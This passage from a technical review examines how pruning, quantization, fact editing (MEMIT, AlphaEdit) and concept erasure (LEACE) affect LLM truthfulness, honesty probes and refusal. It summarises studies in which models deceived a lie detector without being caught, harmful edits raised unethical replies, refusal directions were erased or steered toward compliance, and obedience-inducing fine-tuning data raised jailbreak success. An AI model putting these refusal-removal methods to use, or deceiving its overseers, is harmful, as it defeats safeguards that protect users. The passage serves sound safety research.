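For the second calibration set, Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o expand TruthfulQA questions and their correct answers into longer passages in the style of web text. The set contained 64 of these passages and 64 samples of ordinary web text.

The paper's headline result of 88% accuracy combines the TruthfulQA text with TPLO and the TTPD probe. Wanda alone reaches 85.6%. OWL's allocation adds 2.2 points, TPLO another 0.1 and the text 0.8, for a total of 88.7%, which recovers about 40% of the accuracy lost with Wanda. With the other three probes, the text lowered TPLO's accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

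Fu and colleagues ran the same comparison on Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Across the three models, four pruning methods and four probes, the TruthfulQA text raised accuracy in 30 of 48 cases, but the average gain over all 48 was only 0.2 points. They acknowledge that the benefit is inconsistent and suggest that pruning mainly preserves weights that matter for syntax rather than truth. Another possibility is that ordinary web text already activates the channels that carry the signal, so more statements of fact add little. By contrast, harmful requests preserved more jailbreak resistance than ordinary instructions did in most of Chhabra and Khalili's comparisons.

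The benefit was more consistent on TruthfulQA. In the two Llama models, the mixed set raised MC1 scores by 1.0 to 1.3 points with Wanda, OWL and TPLO, and the share of truthful replies by about 1 point. These gains amount to only about ten questions. They also might not extend to new questions, because the calibration passages came from the test's own questions and stated the correct answers. This is much less serious than training on the test, since Wanda uses the passages only to measure how large each channel's activations are.

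Changing the decoding method helped more. DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers, raised the share of truthful replies from 55.1% to 59.2% in Llama 3.1 pruned by Wanda with ordinary calibration text. It also raised the original model's share from 60.1% to 64.1%, so it improves truthfulness in general rather than specifically repairing pruning damage.

### Quantized models and instructions to lie

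*Quantized but Deceptive?* also asked models to label statements as true or false. Four-bit builds mostly matched their originals. Llama 3.1 8B labeled 97.2% of simple statements correctly before quantization, 95.1% after AWQ and 96.8% after GPTQ. Qwen2.5 14B was an exception. AWQ lowered its accuracy on pairs of statements joined by "and" from 91.8% to 73.7%, while GPTQ raised it to 93.4%. This loss of accuracy occurred with AWQ, which makes less use of H than GPTQ does. One of the 2-bit Llama builds labeled only 49.4% of negated statements correctly, no better than guessing.

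The researchers then added instructions to be honest, neutral or deceptive, in six wordings each. One deceptive version told the model that it was a dishonest assistant that always lies. The deceptive instructions often made models give false labels at 16, 4 and 2 bits alike, so the experiment does not show that quantization makes models more deceptive. A false answer on request is also not much like a lie, because the user who asked for it would not be misled. The test mainly measures how well a model follows an unusual instruction.

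Probes still worked under these instructions. In Llama 3.1 8B, their accuracy rose to nearly 100% in the later layers and was almost the same at each layer for the original model and the AWQ build. These probes read the activation just before the model's answer, whereas those in the pruning study read it at the end of a bare statement, so the two sets of accuracies aren't directly comparable.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports a strong signal separating true from false answers in three other 4-bit NF4 builds, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. A linear probe scored a true answer above a false one about 90% to 92% of the time on TruthfulQA and at least 92% of the time on three other datasets. The study has no 16-bit comparison, so it doesn't show how much quantization weakened the signal.

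*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) comes closer to measuring deception. It reports how often models trained under a lie detector's supervision deceived without being caught. For Llama 70B, this rate was the same with a 4-bit base model as with a 16-bit one, within the error bars. But the 4-bit models were quantized before this training, which differs from compressing a model after it has learned to be honest.

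### Sycophancy and admitting ignorance

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can be a failure of honesty when the user is wrong about a fact. Von Rad and colleagues average it with misinformation and hallucination in their truthfulness score, so a change in that score doesn't show whether sycophancy changed.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) measures how often models cave, or give up an answer under pressure, and how position in the prompt affects this. It includes a small check of quantization on Qwen3 4B. The 4-bit and full-precision versions gave the same initial answer to 39 of 40 questions, and the position effect was −7.8 points at 4 bits and −11.1 points at full precision. This suggests that quantization did not create the effect, but the check doesn't compare the overall rate of caving.

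Evidence on admitting ignorance is also indirect. Under the free-form TruthfulQA prompt, models are supposed to reply "I have no comment" unless they are certain. The share of informative replies fell by about 4 points in the 4-bit builds of Llama 3.1 8B and rose by 17 points in one 2-bit build, which could mean that the 2-bit build admitted ignorance less often. But some uninformative replies were not simple admissions of ignorance. The original model's replies were uninformative 72.5% of the time and truthful only 60.1% of the time, so at least 12% were both uninformative and untruthful.

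A model's stated uncertainty can also differ from the probabilities it computes. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024) examines how GPTQ changes those probabilities and how well they match the model's accuracy. After compression, a model's probabilities could still match its accuracy even if it no longer tells users when it is unsure.

### Whether ordinary text triggers honesty

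The argument that covariance-weighted methods erase rarely used directions applies less well to honesty than to refusal. Encyclopedia articles consist mostly of true statements, and predicting them requires the model to recall facts constantly. Covariance-weighted methods should therefore protect the common parts of factual recall, though perhaps not obscure facts.

The direction that separates true from false statements could still be rarely active, if activations along it stay near zero on true statements and become large only on false ones. Researchers could compute the calibration energy of the direction found by the mass-mean probe, using the same formula as for the refusal direction.

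Admissions of ignorance and situations that reward lying are much rarer in such text. A method could preserve a model's knowledge and still change what the model asserts under pressure. Accuracy and honesty vary separately in uncompressed models. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

The clearest test would be to run their benchmark on a model and its compressed copies. A literature search found no such experiment, so nobody has shown that compression reduces honesty in this sense more than it reduces general ability, or that it reduces honesty at all. The benchmark counts a reply as a lie only if it contradicts a consistent belief, and a badly compressed model may no longer answer consistently. Its honesty score could then rise simply because it has fewer beliefs to contradict. Researchers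 could avoid this by using only facts on which the original and the compressed copy both answer consistently when asked neutrally.

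## Editing facts with MEMIT and erasing concepts with LEACE

Quantization and pruning change almost every layer of a model to save memory, while MEMIT rewrites only chosen facts in a few layers and LEACE removes only one concept from the model's activations. Like GPTQ, both use statistics from a sample of activations to limit side effects, so they only slightly penalize large changes along directions that are rare in that sample.

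### Keys, values and the MEMIT update

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, an editing method that treats the second linear layer of a feed-forward block as a memory. The layer's input is a key and its output is a value. When a model processes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the key at the last token of the name identifies the subject, and the layer adds a value that helps the model continue with "basketball". To change the continuation to "baseball", MEMIT changes the weights so that the same key retrieves a different value.

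MEMIT first searches for a vector that, when added to the running state at that token, makes the model predict the new answer. It then spreads this change over several layers (six in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights). It edits the layers in order and recomputes the activations after each one. To make the edit work in different contexts, it averages each key over prompts that begin with different random text.

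Within one layer, the update has an exact formula. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys that the layer already handles, let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the new facts, and let R contain the change in output that each new key needs. Meng and colleagues assume that training left the weights as the least-squares fit to the old keys and values. Adding Δ to the weights then increases the squared error on the old keys by exactly ‖ΔK₀‖², because the terms linear in Δ cancel at a minimum. MEMIT chooses Δ to minimize

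‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖ΔK₁ − R‖²

The first term penalizes changes to old outputs, and the second penalizes failure to store the new facts. At the minimum, the derivative is zero:

ΔK₀K₀ᵀ + (ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ = 0

Writing C₀ for K₀K₀ᵀ and solving for Δ gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The formula requires only C₀, not a list of all the keys that a trained layer already handles, which nobody can produce. Meng and colleagues estimate C₀ as λH, where H is the second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs on a sample of text, usually Wikipedia articles. The constant λ, typically 15,000, sets the weight on preserving the old behavior. The penalty for changing old outputs is therefore λ tr(ΔHΔᵀ), which is GPTQ's objective multiplied by a constant.

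### One edit worked through

With a single new fact, K₁ has one column k and R has one column r. The formula becomes

Δ = r kᵀC₀⁻¹ / (1 + kᵀC₀⁻¹k)

Suppose a layer has two inputs and C₀ = diag(1, 0.01), so the first direction has 100 times as much energy as the second. The key of the edited subject is k = (1, 0.1). Then kᵀC₀⁻¹ = (1, 10) and kᵀC₀⁻¹k = 1 + 1 = 2, which gives

Δ = r × (1, 10)/3 ≈ r × (0.33, 3.33)

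As a check, multiplying (1, 10)/3 by C₀ + kkᵀ, whose rows are (2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.02), gives (1, 0.1). This is kᵀ, as the general formula requires.

The output for the edited key moves by 0.67r, two-thirds of the requested change. The output for the typical key (1, 0) moves by 0.33r, and the output for the rare key (0, 1) moves by 3.33r, five times as much as the edited key's. The smallest weight change with the same effect on the edited key would be r × (0.66, 0.066). It would move the typical key's output twice as far as MEMIT does, but the rare key's output only a fiftieth as far.

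The rare key in this example is also unusually strong. If λ is 1, activations in the sample typically have a strength of only 0.1 along the second direction, which moves the output by 0.33r, as the typical key does. An edit does unusual damage only on inputs that activate a rare direction much more strongly than the sample does, as harmful requests might.

In a large layer, MEMIT avoids disturbing ordinary text by putting most of an edit into rare directions. Each direction contributes to kᵀH⁻¹k the square of the key's component along it, divided by the direction's energy. This contribution averages 1 over the sample for every direction, common or rare. Keys in GPT-J's feed-forward blocks have 16,384 dimensions, so if 100 directions are common, they provide less than 1% of an edit's effect on an average key.

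However, every shift from a single edit points along r, which MEMIT computed to make the model output "baseball". The edit affects refusal only if r overlaps with directions that later layers use to refuse, or if the shift is large enough to disrupt the model in general. Making many edits, each with a different r, makes both more likely.

Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 real facts into GPT-J. The edited model answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of their paraphrases correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. ROME, an earlier method that they applied to one fact at a time, reduced that accuracy to 0.9%. These results show that MEMIT protects ordinary facts well, but they provide no evidence about refusal because the tests contain only factual questions.

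### Safety scores after ordinary fact edits

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, mostly edited models one fact at a time and tested them after various numbers of edits. This is harder than inserting all the facts together, because each update ignores the other facts' keys. Suppose 100 edits like the one above require unrelated changes of the same size. Their shifts partly cancel, so the total is about √100 = 10 times the shift from one edit, or 3.3 for the typical key and 33 for the rare one. So the rare key's output moves as far after one edit as the typical key's does after 100. If refusal depends on rare keys, it should fail long before general ability does.

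Li and colleagues measured safety with TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, in which a model classifies statements as hateful or not. The table shows their percentage scores for Llama 2 7B Chat on these tests and on MMLU, a knowledge test used to measure general ability. PMET is in the same family as MEMIT, MEND uses a second network to compute the update, and KN changes individual neurons.

| Method and number of edits | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
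|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 30.2 | 51.8 |
| MEMIT, 10 | 47.0 | 29.3 | 51.5 |
| MEMIT, 50 | 46.8 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| MEMIT, 100 | 44.9 | 24.7 | 49.0 |
| ROME, 10 | 45.8 | 29.6 | 50.8 |
| ROME, 50 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 49.6 |
| ROME, 100 | 0.1 | 29.7 | 51.4 |
| PMET, 100 | 45.9 | 29.6 | 51.7 |
| MEND, 100 | 47.3 | 30.4 | 51.5 |
| KN, 10 | 0.0 | 22.8 | 43.3 |

The result for 100 MEMIT edits looks most like a selective loss, but the content of the edits may explain it. TruthfulQA fell by 5.5 points, more than three times the standard error of a single score, while MMLU and three other general tests each fell by less than 2 points. The edits came from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements, and inserting 100 of them may be enough to make a model choose false answers more often. The base version of Llama 2 fits this explanation, since its TruthfulQA score fell from 25.2% to 19.2%,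 lower than most completely broken models scored. Repeating the experiment with true facts would show how much of the loss comes from the content of the edits.

Mistral 7B Instruct showed a different pattern. After 50 MEMIT edits, its MMLU score had fallen from 53.5% to 53.3%, and its two safety scores had each fallen by just over 1 point. After 100 edits, its MMLU score was zero. Li and colleagues also tried 10,000 successive edits on several models, which then responded to every input with an empty string or random characters.

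A broken model can't be told apart from a safe one by these safety scores. After 100 ROME edits, Llama 2 Chat scored almost zero on MMLU, yet both of its safety scores were within 0.5 points of the original model's. MMLU required the model to write its answer, while the safety tests only compared the probabilities of given options. On ToxiGen, several broken models scored exactly 43.3% or 56.7%. These two scores add up to 100%, so the models probably gave the same answer to every statement. The original chat model did no better than a model that always gives whichever answer is correct more often.

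Li and colleagues' study doesn't show whether ordinary fact edits weaken refusal, because neither of its safety tests, TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, contains requests that a model should refuse. They conclude that even dozens of edits can compromise safety, but 50 MEMIT edits to Llama 2 Chat lowered TruthfulQA by only 2.1 points and ToxiGen by 0.2. With ROME, 50 edits lowered the scores more, but the model's general ability also fell severely.

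### Edits with harmful content

Hazra, Layek and colleagues did measure answers to harmful questions in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (2024), but their edits inserted harmful content. They stored one harmful question and its answer in a model, then asked it other harmful questions on the same topic or different topics. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each reply was unethical. The table gives the share of unethical replies from Llama 2 7B Chat before and after one ROME edit, averaged over the topics in each dataset. The first dataset covers six sensitive topics, such as hate speech and weapons. The second covers ten broad subjects, such as history and medicine.

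| Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive topics, same topic as the edit | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| Sensitive topics, other topics | 31.4% | 33.8% |
| Broad subjects, same subject as the edit | 21.7% | 24.8% |
| Broad subjects, other subjects | 21.9% | 22.2% |

Harm increased mostly on the topic of the edit, and the increases on other topics were small enough to be due to chance. If the edit had generally damaged refusal through rare directions, the model should also have refused harmful questions on other topics less often. The large increase on the same sensitive topics more likely occurred because what the edit taught the model carried over to questions with similar keys.

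MEMIT had a smaller effect than ROME. Hazra and colleagues emphasize the 21% of replies that changed from ethical to unethical after a MEMIT edit, but roughly 13% changed in the other direction, so the share of unethical replies rose by only 7 points, from 28.0% to 35.0%. When they added an instruction to think step by step, the share hardly changed, from 19.9% before the edit to 19.7% after.

The direction of the effect also varied between models and topics. In Gemma 7B, one ROME edit raised the average share of unethical replies from 16.2% to 24.2%, but on questions about weapons the share fell from 37.3% to 8.5%. In Mistral 7B, the average rose by less than 3 percentage points.

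General ability was almost unaffected. Llama 2's MMLU accuracy was 46.86% before editing and between 46.6% and 46.9% in the edited models that Hazra and colleagues report. Safety fell disproportionately, but this is poor evidence about covariance weighting, because a harmful edit is supposed to make a harmful answer more likely. They did not test an edit that inserts a harmless fact about the same topic. Such an edit would use a similar key and similar weighting, so any loss of refusal after it would be a side effect.

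### AlphaEdit's null-space constraint

AlphaEdit is designed to prevent damage from successive edits. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that AlphaEdit constrains each update to the null space of the keys whose behavior it should preserve, K₀. This space is the set of directions along which those keys have no component. If P is the projection onto it, AlphaEdit replaces the update Δ with one of the form ΔP. Since PK₀ = 0, no edit changes the outputs for the preserved keys.

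The guarantee covers only the sampled keys and others that lie in the same directions. In the two-input example, suppose AlphaEdit treats the second direction, which has an energy of 0.01, as empty and so must put the whole edit there. To move the edited key's output by the same 0.67r, it needs the update r × (0, 6.67). The typical key's output stays the same, but the rare key's output moves by 6.67r, twice as far as with MEMIT. A stronger guarantee for ordinary text therefore requires larger changes along the directions that ordinary text doesn't use.

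This matters for refusal only if harmful requests activate those directions. AlphaSteer strengthens refusal with a correction that vanishes on harmless prompts, and its results suggest that harmful requests sometimes do activate them. But AlphaSteer works on the running state, and the empty directions may be different for the keys inside feed-forward blocks, which AlphaEdit works on.

The null space is also estimated from a limited sample of keys, so some of each edit leaks into directions that other text uses. According to *FedAlphaEdit*, BetaEdit (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measures this leakage and how it accumulates over successive edits. A larger and more varied sample would reduce the leakage. If the sample included harmful requests paired with refusals, the constraint would protect the keys behind refusal as strictly as any others.

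*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) tests the effect of ordinary edits with XSTest, which covers both refusal and over-refusal and is more suitable here than TruthfulQA or ToxiGen. It follows four models through 10,000 edits and, every 1,000 edits, tests them on XSTest, reading comprehension, and common-sense reasoning, which allows a direct comparison between refusal and general ability. However, testing only every 1,000 edits could miss a period in which only refusal has failed, since Li and colleagues saw some models collapse within 100 edits.

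To test the weighting itself, researchers would insert true, harmless facts into two copies of a chat model, one with MEMIT and the other with a version of MEMIT that replaces H with a multiple of the identity matrix. They would choose λ so that both versions store the same share of the new facts, then count how many harmful requests each model refuses after 10, 30 and 100 edits. If the weighting is harmful, the models edited with standard MEMIT should refuse fewer of these requests than the others, even though they retain more general ability.

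### How LEACE removes a concept

LEACE changes activations instead of weights. For a concept with two classes, such as whether a biography describes a woman, let the label z be 0 or 1. Let x be an activation with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and let the vector a hold the covariance of each entry of x with z. The vector a is parallel to the difference between the two classes' mean activations.

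*LEACE* (2023) proves that if the two classes have the same mean activation, no linear classifier can predict the label better than one that ignores the activation, and that the converse also holds. The means are equal exactly when a is zero, so LEACE sets a to zero with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

The solution follows one number at a time. Suppose LEACE changes number i of the activation by −u·(x − μ), for some vector u. This removes the number's covariance aᵢ with the label if u·a = aᵢ, and the average squared change is uᵀΣu. Minimizing this under the constraint gives u = aᵢΣ⁻¹a/(aᵀΣ⁻¹a). Applying the result to every number in the activation gives

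x′ = x − s·a, where s = aᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (aᵀΣ⁻¹a)

The score s is a rescaled linear prediction of the label. LEACE computes it for each activation and subtracts that multiple of a. (If the sample has no variance along some direction, LEACE uses a pseudoinverse, which ignores that direction in the score.)

For example, let Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and a = (0.3, 0.03). Then Σ⁻¹a = (0.3, 3) and aᵀΣ⁻¹a = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. An activation that deviates from the mean by (1, 0) has a score of 0.3/0.18 ≈ 1.67, so LEACE changes it by −1.67 × (0.3, 0.03) = (−0.5, −0.05). An activation that deviates by (0, 1) has a score of 3/0.18 ≈ 16.7, so LEACE changes it by (−5, −0.5). A unit deviation in the rare direction causes a change ten times as large as one in the common direction, and most of that change is along the common direction.

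A plain orthogonal projection, which deletes the component along a, would also remove all linear information about the label. It would move the common deviation by about 1 and the rare one by about 0.1, whereas LEACE moves them by about 0.5 and 5. LEACE still makes the smaller change on average, with a mean squared change of 0.51 compared with 0.99, because the sample contains very few large deviations in the rare direction, where a unit deviation is ten standard deviations from the mean.

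### Differences from the other methods

LEACE is narrower than GPTQ or MEMIT in that it moves every activation along a single vector, a. It can affect refusal in two ways. If refusal correlates with the erased label, a points partly along the refusal direction, and subtracting it directly strengthens or weakens refusal. If harmful requests deviate strongly in a rare direction that contributes to the score, LEACE may move their activations far outside the normal range, even when a has little to do with refusal.

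A rare direction that is unrelated to the label contributes nothing to the score if it is also uncorrelated with the other directions. In a small sample, however, it will seem slightly related to the label by chance. With 300 examples split evenly between the classes, the chance correlation is typically about 0.06. For a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, that gives a covariance of about 0.003. Dividing by the variance of 0.01 gives a weight of about 0.3. The common direction in the example above has the same weight, but its covariance is 100 times larger. A harmful request could then get a large score because of a chance correlation.

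LEACE also subtracts the mean when computing the covariance, while GPTQ and MEMIT don't. If activations on harmless text always stay close to −5 along a refusal direction, with a standard deviation of 0.1, GPTQ would protect that direction because it keeps the mean. LEACE would treat the direction as rare because the variance is only 0.01.

### Evidence from ordinary text

On text like the sample it was fitted on, LEACE usually does less damage than unweighted erasure. *LEACE* removed gender information from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, and then trained a classifier to predict professions from biographies. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the average gap in true positive rate between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

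The paper also removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of larger models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. SAL, an erasure method that ignores correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. As a control, erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69, which shows that removing a few dimensions does no harm by itself. But both the sample and the test came from ordinary training text, so damage to rarely triggered behavior would not appear in these losses. The paper calls for experiments with narrower concepts and tests of behavior.

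### LEACE on models that refuse

There is little direct evidence on how LEACE affects refusal, and the existing studies erased concepts closely connected to the refusals they measured. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tested whether models refuse political requests because the requests are harmful or because they are political. They built a set of 3,600 politically sensitive prompts and used LEACE to erase the concept "political" from two chat models. Refusals fell from 63.1% to 14.9% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.0% to 9.4% in OLMo 7B.

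These are large changes, but the erased concept was politics and every test prompt was political. If the models were refusing because of the political content, a lower refusal rate is the intended result. It doesn't show that the models would also stop refusing to help with a bomb. Yadav and colleagues sensibly used harmful but nonpolitical prompts as the comparison class. If they had used harmless prompts, the political label would have correlated with harmfulness, and LEACE would have erased information about harm as well as politics. Measuring refusals of the harmful, nonpolitical prompts afterward would show whether the erasure also weakened other refusals.

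General damage to the model may also explain some of the change. Yadav and colleagues fitted LEACE on only 300 prompts, while Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 numbers, so chance correlations could have affected many directions. They excluded irrelevant or nonsensical replies from the refusal rate and did not report how many the erasure produced. LlamaGuard 3, which classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, stopped giving usable answers after they applied LEACE to it, but PromptGuard, another classifier, was unaffected. A random erasure of the same size, as in the part-of-speech experiment, would have helped separate loss of the political concept from general damage.

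Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, aimed at refusal itself. Their method, affine concept editing, sets the amount of refusal in an activation directly. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the mean activations on harmless and harmful prompts, let d = μ₁ − μ₀, and let e be d scaled to length one. The edited activation is

x′ = x − (x·e)e + (μ₀·e)e + αd

The first subtraction removes the activation's component along d. The next term adds back the average component on harmless prompts, and αd adds the chosen amount of refusal. At α = 0 the component equals the harmless average, and at α = 1 it equals the harmful average.

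Arditi and colleagues' method instead sets the component along the refusal direction to zero, which may not correspond to either kind of prompt. Marshall and colleagues found that removing the direction this way made RWKV v5, a recurrent model, produce nonsense, while their own method at α = 0 gave a coherent answer to the same harmful request. Across ten models, their method controlled refusal more consistently than adding the refusal direction alone. In Llama 3 8B, values of α slightly below 0 and above 1 worked best, producing compliance and refusal respectively, almost regardless of the prompt.

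Marshall and colleagues also tried LEACE in preliminary experiments. It did not make their control of refusal more consistent, and in many cases it made it worse. They don't give figures or a cause. LEACE's weighting may be the cause, because it can amplify a deviation in a rare direction, while affine concept editing uses only the two means and cannot. Another possibility is that models represent refusal partly in nonlinear ways, which they suggest as a question for further research.

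Linear erasure leaves nonlinear information behind. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, applied LEACE to image datasets before training classifiers on them. This consistently slowed learning and raised the final loss, but LEACE equalizes only the classes' means, so differences in their covariances can remain. A chat model might likewise still recognize harmful requests after LEACE has removed all linear information about harm.

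Researchers could test for accidental damage more cleanly by erasing a concept unrelated to safety, such as part of speech, from a chat model and then measuring how often it refuses harmful requests. They could compare LEACE with an orthogonal projection that removes the same linear information, and with erasing random directions. If LEACE alone changed the refusal rate, or changed it much more than the projection did, the covariance weighting would be the likely cause.

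## Calibration sets and other ways to preserve safety behavior

A developer who wants a compressed model to keep refusing harmful requests can change the calibration text, change what the method minimizes, or repair the model afterward. Changing the calibration text is the easiest option, and it follows from the argument from rare directions. It only affects methods that use calibration activations, so it could not have prevented the shifts Kaya found under round-to-nearest.

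### What default calibration sets contain

Frantar and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens each (about 262,000 tokens) from C4, a filtered collection of web pages from 2019. SparseGPT and Wanda used the same number of passages from the same source. AWQ used a small sample from the Pile, which combines web pages with books, scientific papers, computer code and other text. WikiText-2, a collection of highly rated Wikipedia articles, is another common source. *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used 128 samples from it.

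All three collections are older than today's chat assistants, so they contain no conversations in a current model's chat format and no refusals by such a model, although similar text might appear in a novel or on a forum. C4's creators also discarded every page containing a word from a list of obscene terms, which probably removed some of the text closest to harmful requests.

More calibration text of the same kind helps little. When Lv and colleagues quantized Qwen2.5-7B to 3 bits with AWQ, perplexity was 8.09 with 16 calibration samples, 8.21 with 32, 8.01 with 64 and 8.16 with 128.

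### Mixing safety text into H

Suppose a share q of the calibration tokens comes from safety-related conversations and the rest from ordinary text. The second-moment matrix is then

H = (1 − q)H_typical + qH_safety

GPTQ's objective becomes the same weighted average of the errors on the two kinds of text.

In the two-weight example, let the rare input (1, −1) stand for harmful requests, and let q be its share of the calibration set. The weights (0, 0) have an average squared error of 0.64(1 − q), and the weights (0, 1) have 0.04(1 − q) + q. These are equal at q = 0.6/1.6 = 37.5%. Below that share, GPTQ still produces (0, 1), and the error on the rare input stays at 1. If the rare input is ten times as strong, (10, −10), it has 100 times the energy, and the threshold drops to 0.6/100.6, or about 0.6%.

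A real layer has many rows, each with its own threshold, so the effect is gradual. Averaged over all starting weights, the squared error on the original rare input is about 5/12 when q is close to zero. When q is 10%, that error falls to 4.2/12, while the error on the typical input rises by 4%. When q is 37.5%, the error on the rare input falls to 2.6/12, but the error on the typical input has risen by 56%. SparseGPT adjusts weights without rounding them, so it responds gradually even in a single row. With weights of (0.4, 0.4) and a q of 10%, its error on the rare input falls from 0.8 to 0.72.

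Harmful requests are short, so it takes many of them to make q large. Adding 128 requests with brief refusals, at 60 tokens each, to the usual 262,000 tokens gives a q of 2.8%. If refusal mainly depends on five tokens between the request and the reply, those tokens make up 0.24% of the calibration set. Reaching a q of 37.5% would take about 2,600 such conversations. A small addition can therefore protect features that are strong on harmful requests and almost absent from ordinary text, but it does little for features that are weak on harmful requests.

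Reweighting the 128 conversations so that each token counts about 20 times in H has the same effect on q as collecting 2,600 conversations. However, it adds no new directions, so GPTQ may preserve the model's handling of those particular wordings better than refusal in general.

Damping needs no safety text because it raises the penalty in every direction. This makes it useful against harmful requests missing from the calibration set, but it also protects thousands of irrelevant directions and so loses more of GPTQ's advantage on ordinary text.

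### What to put in the calibration set

Chhabra and Khalili provide the most direct evidence for including refused harmful requests in the calibration set. Their Wanda-pruned models usually resisted attacks better when calibrated with such requests than with ordinary instructions. Adding safety-related text does not always help, since TruthfulQA passages barely improved the detection of true statements in pruned models. The evidence for other additions to the calibration set is mostly indirect.

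Calibrating on the model's own replies makes sense because they produce the activations the model will have in use. Chhabra and Khalili calibrated Llama 3 on refusals written by Llama 2, which may differ from Llama 3's own in wording and in the tokens where the decision to refuse occurs. The chat template should match too, since a calibration set without the chat markers gives no weight to the activations on those markers. A refusal is mostly ordinary apology after the first few words, so many requests with short replies should protect the decision better than a few requests with long ones.

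Blunt requests in a calibration set may not represent disguised ones. In Kaya's experiment, rounding made Llama less likely to comply with jailbreak prompts but did not change its overall compliance when the reply had already begun. A calibration set could include several styles of jailbreak, as long as the developer tests the build on other styles.

Harmless requests that sound dangerous also belong in the calibration set. Unlike safety training, H doesn't favor refusal; it increases the penalty for changing a layer's output on the sampled text, whether the original model refuses or answers. Adding these requests therefore protects the model's tendency to answer them. Abbas and colleagues show that over-refusal can move in either direction at 4 bits. It rose by 5.2 points in Llama 3.2 1B, fell by 7.2 points in SmolLM2 360M, and changed by more in the two small Qwen models. Their 4-bit format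 uses no calibration text, so these results don't test whether adding such requests helps.

The case for including several languages in the calibration set is stronger. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reports how often models replied safely to harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. With GPTQ, the share of safe replies from Llama 3.1 8B fell by 4.6 percentage points in English, 8.4 in Korean and 16.5 in Arabic. For Qwen2.5 7B, it fell by 0.1, 6.8 and 9.1 points. AWQ also did worse in Korean and Arabic than in English on all three models tested.

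One would expect this pattern from calibration on mostly English text. But the Llama GPTQ build's accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, also fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, so the build was badly damaged in general. Replacing some of the English text with the same number of Korean or Arabic tokens would show how much of the loss the calibration set causes.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer also needs to count how many calibration tokens reach each expert. Adding text until every expert receives a minimum number of tokens would help the rarely used experts, including any that mainly process harmful requests. Forcing tokens through experts the router would not choose is less attractive, because H would then describe activations that those experts never receive in use.

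*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of malicious prompts in a calibration set while keeping the rest of the method fixed. When the share rose from 50% to 75%, the proportion of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully fell from 15.8% to 8.7%, while its accuracy on MMLU, the knowledge test, barely changed (47.7% and 47.8%). At 100%, harmful answers nearly disappeared, but only because the model had become incoherent. These figures don't transfer to GPTQ, because Q-realign applies a different loss to malicious prompts instead of just adding them to H.

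### Harmful training examples in Q-resafe

*Q-resafe* appears to show that harmful text makes quantization much more dangerous. The study tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B Instruct at 4 and 8 bits with AWQ and three methods that involve further training (AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA). Those three methods used three kinds of "quantization-assisting datasets": a benign set of ordinary conversations, an identity-shifting set of ten examples that encourage absolute obedience, and a harmful set of ten harmful requests with harmful answers.

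The table gives attack success rates for 4-bit Llama in percent. The top row shows the 16-bit model after fine-tuning on the same kind of examples, and the bottom row shows the paper's proposed repair method.

| Build | Benign | Identity-shifting | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, fine-tuned | not reported | 68.2 | 50.0 |
| AQLM | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| QLoRA | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 |
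| Q-resafe | 1.8 | 13.6 | 13.5 |

The models were trained on these datasets, which is very different from using the data to estimate H. Training on harmful answers teaches a model to give them, and the 16-bit model became unsafe even without quantization. With 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate reached 80.3%, almost the same as AQLM's 81.9%. These results are a good reason to check any data used for training during quantization, but they don't show that harmful requests are dangerous in a GPTQ or Wanda calibration set, where the method only records activations.

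Even the rise on benign data is hard to attribute to quantization. The original Llama had an attack success rate of 0.3%, but the paper gives no result for a 16-bit model fine-tuned on the same benign conversations. In the test for the benign and harmful columns, the model was also told to always execute the user's instructions, and in the test for the identity-shifting column, it was told to be absolutely obedient.

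The most quotable figure for AWQ needs a different baseline. In some tables, an attack success rate of 42.4% at 4 bits appears alongside the original model's 0.3%. But the 42.4% comes from a decoding attack, and the 0.3% does not. The text gives 29.8% as the original model's rate under the attack. According to the detailed results, even that pairing mixes two settings:

| Decoding setting | Original | AWQ, 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit |
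|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8 | 35.5 | 37.1 |
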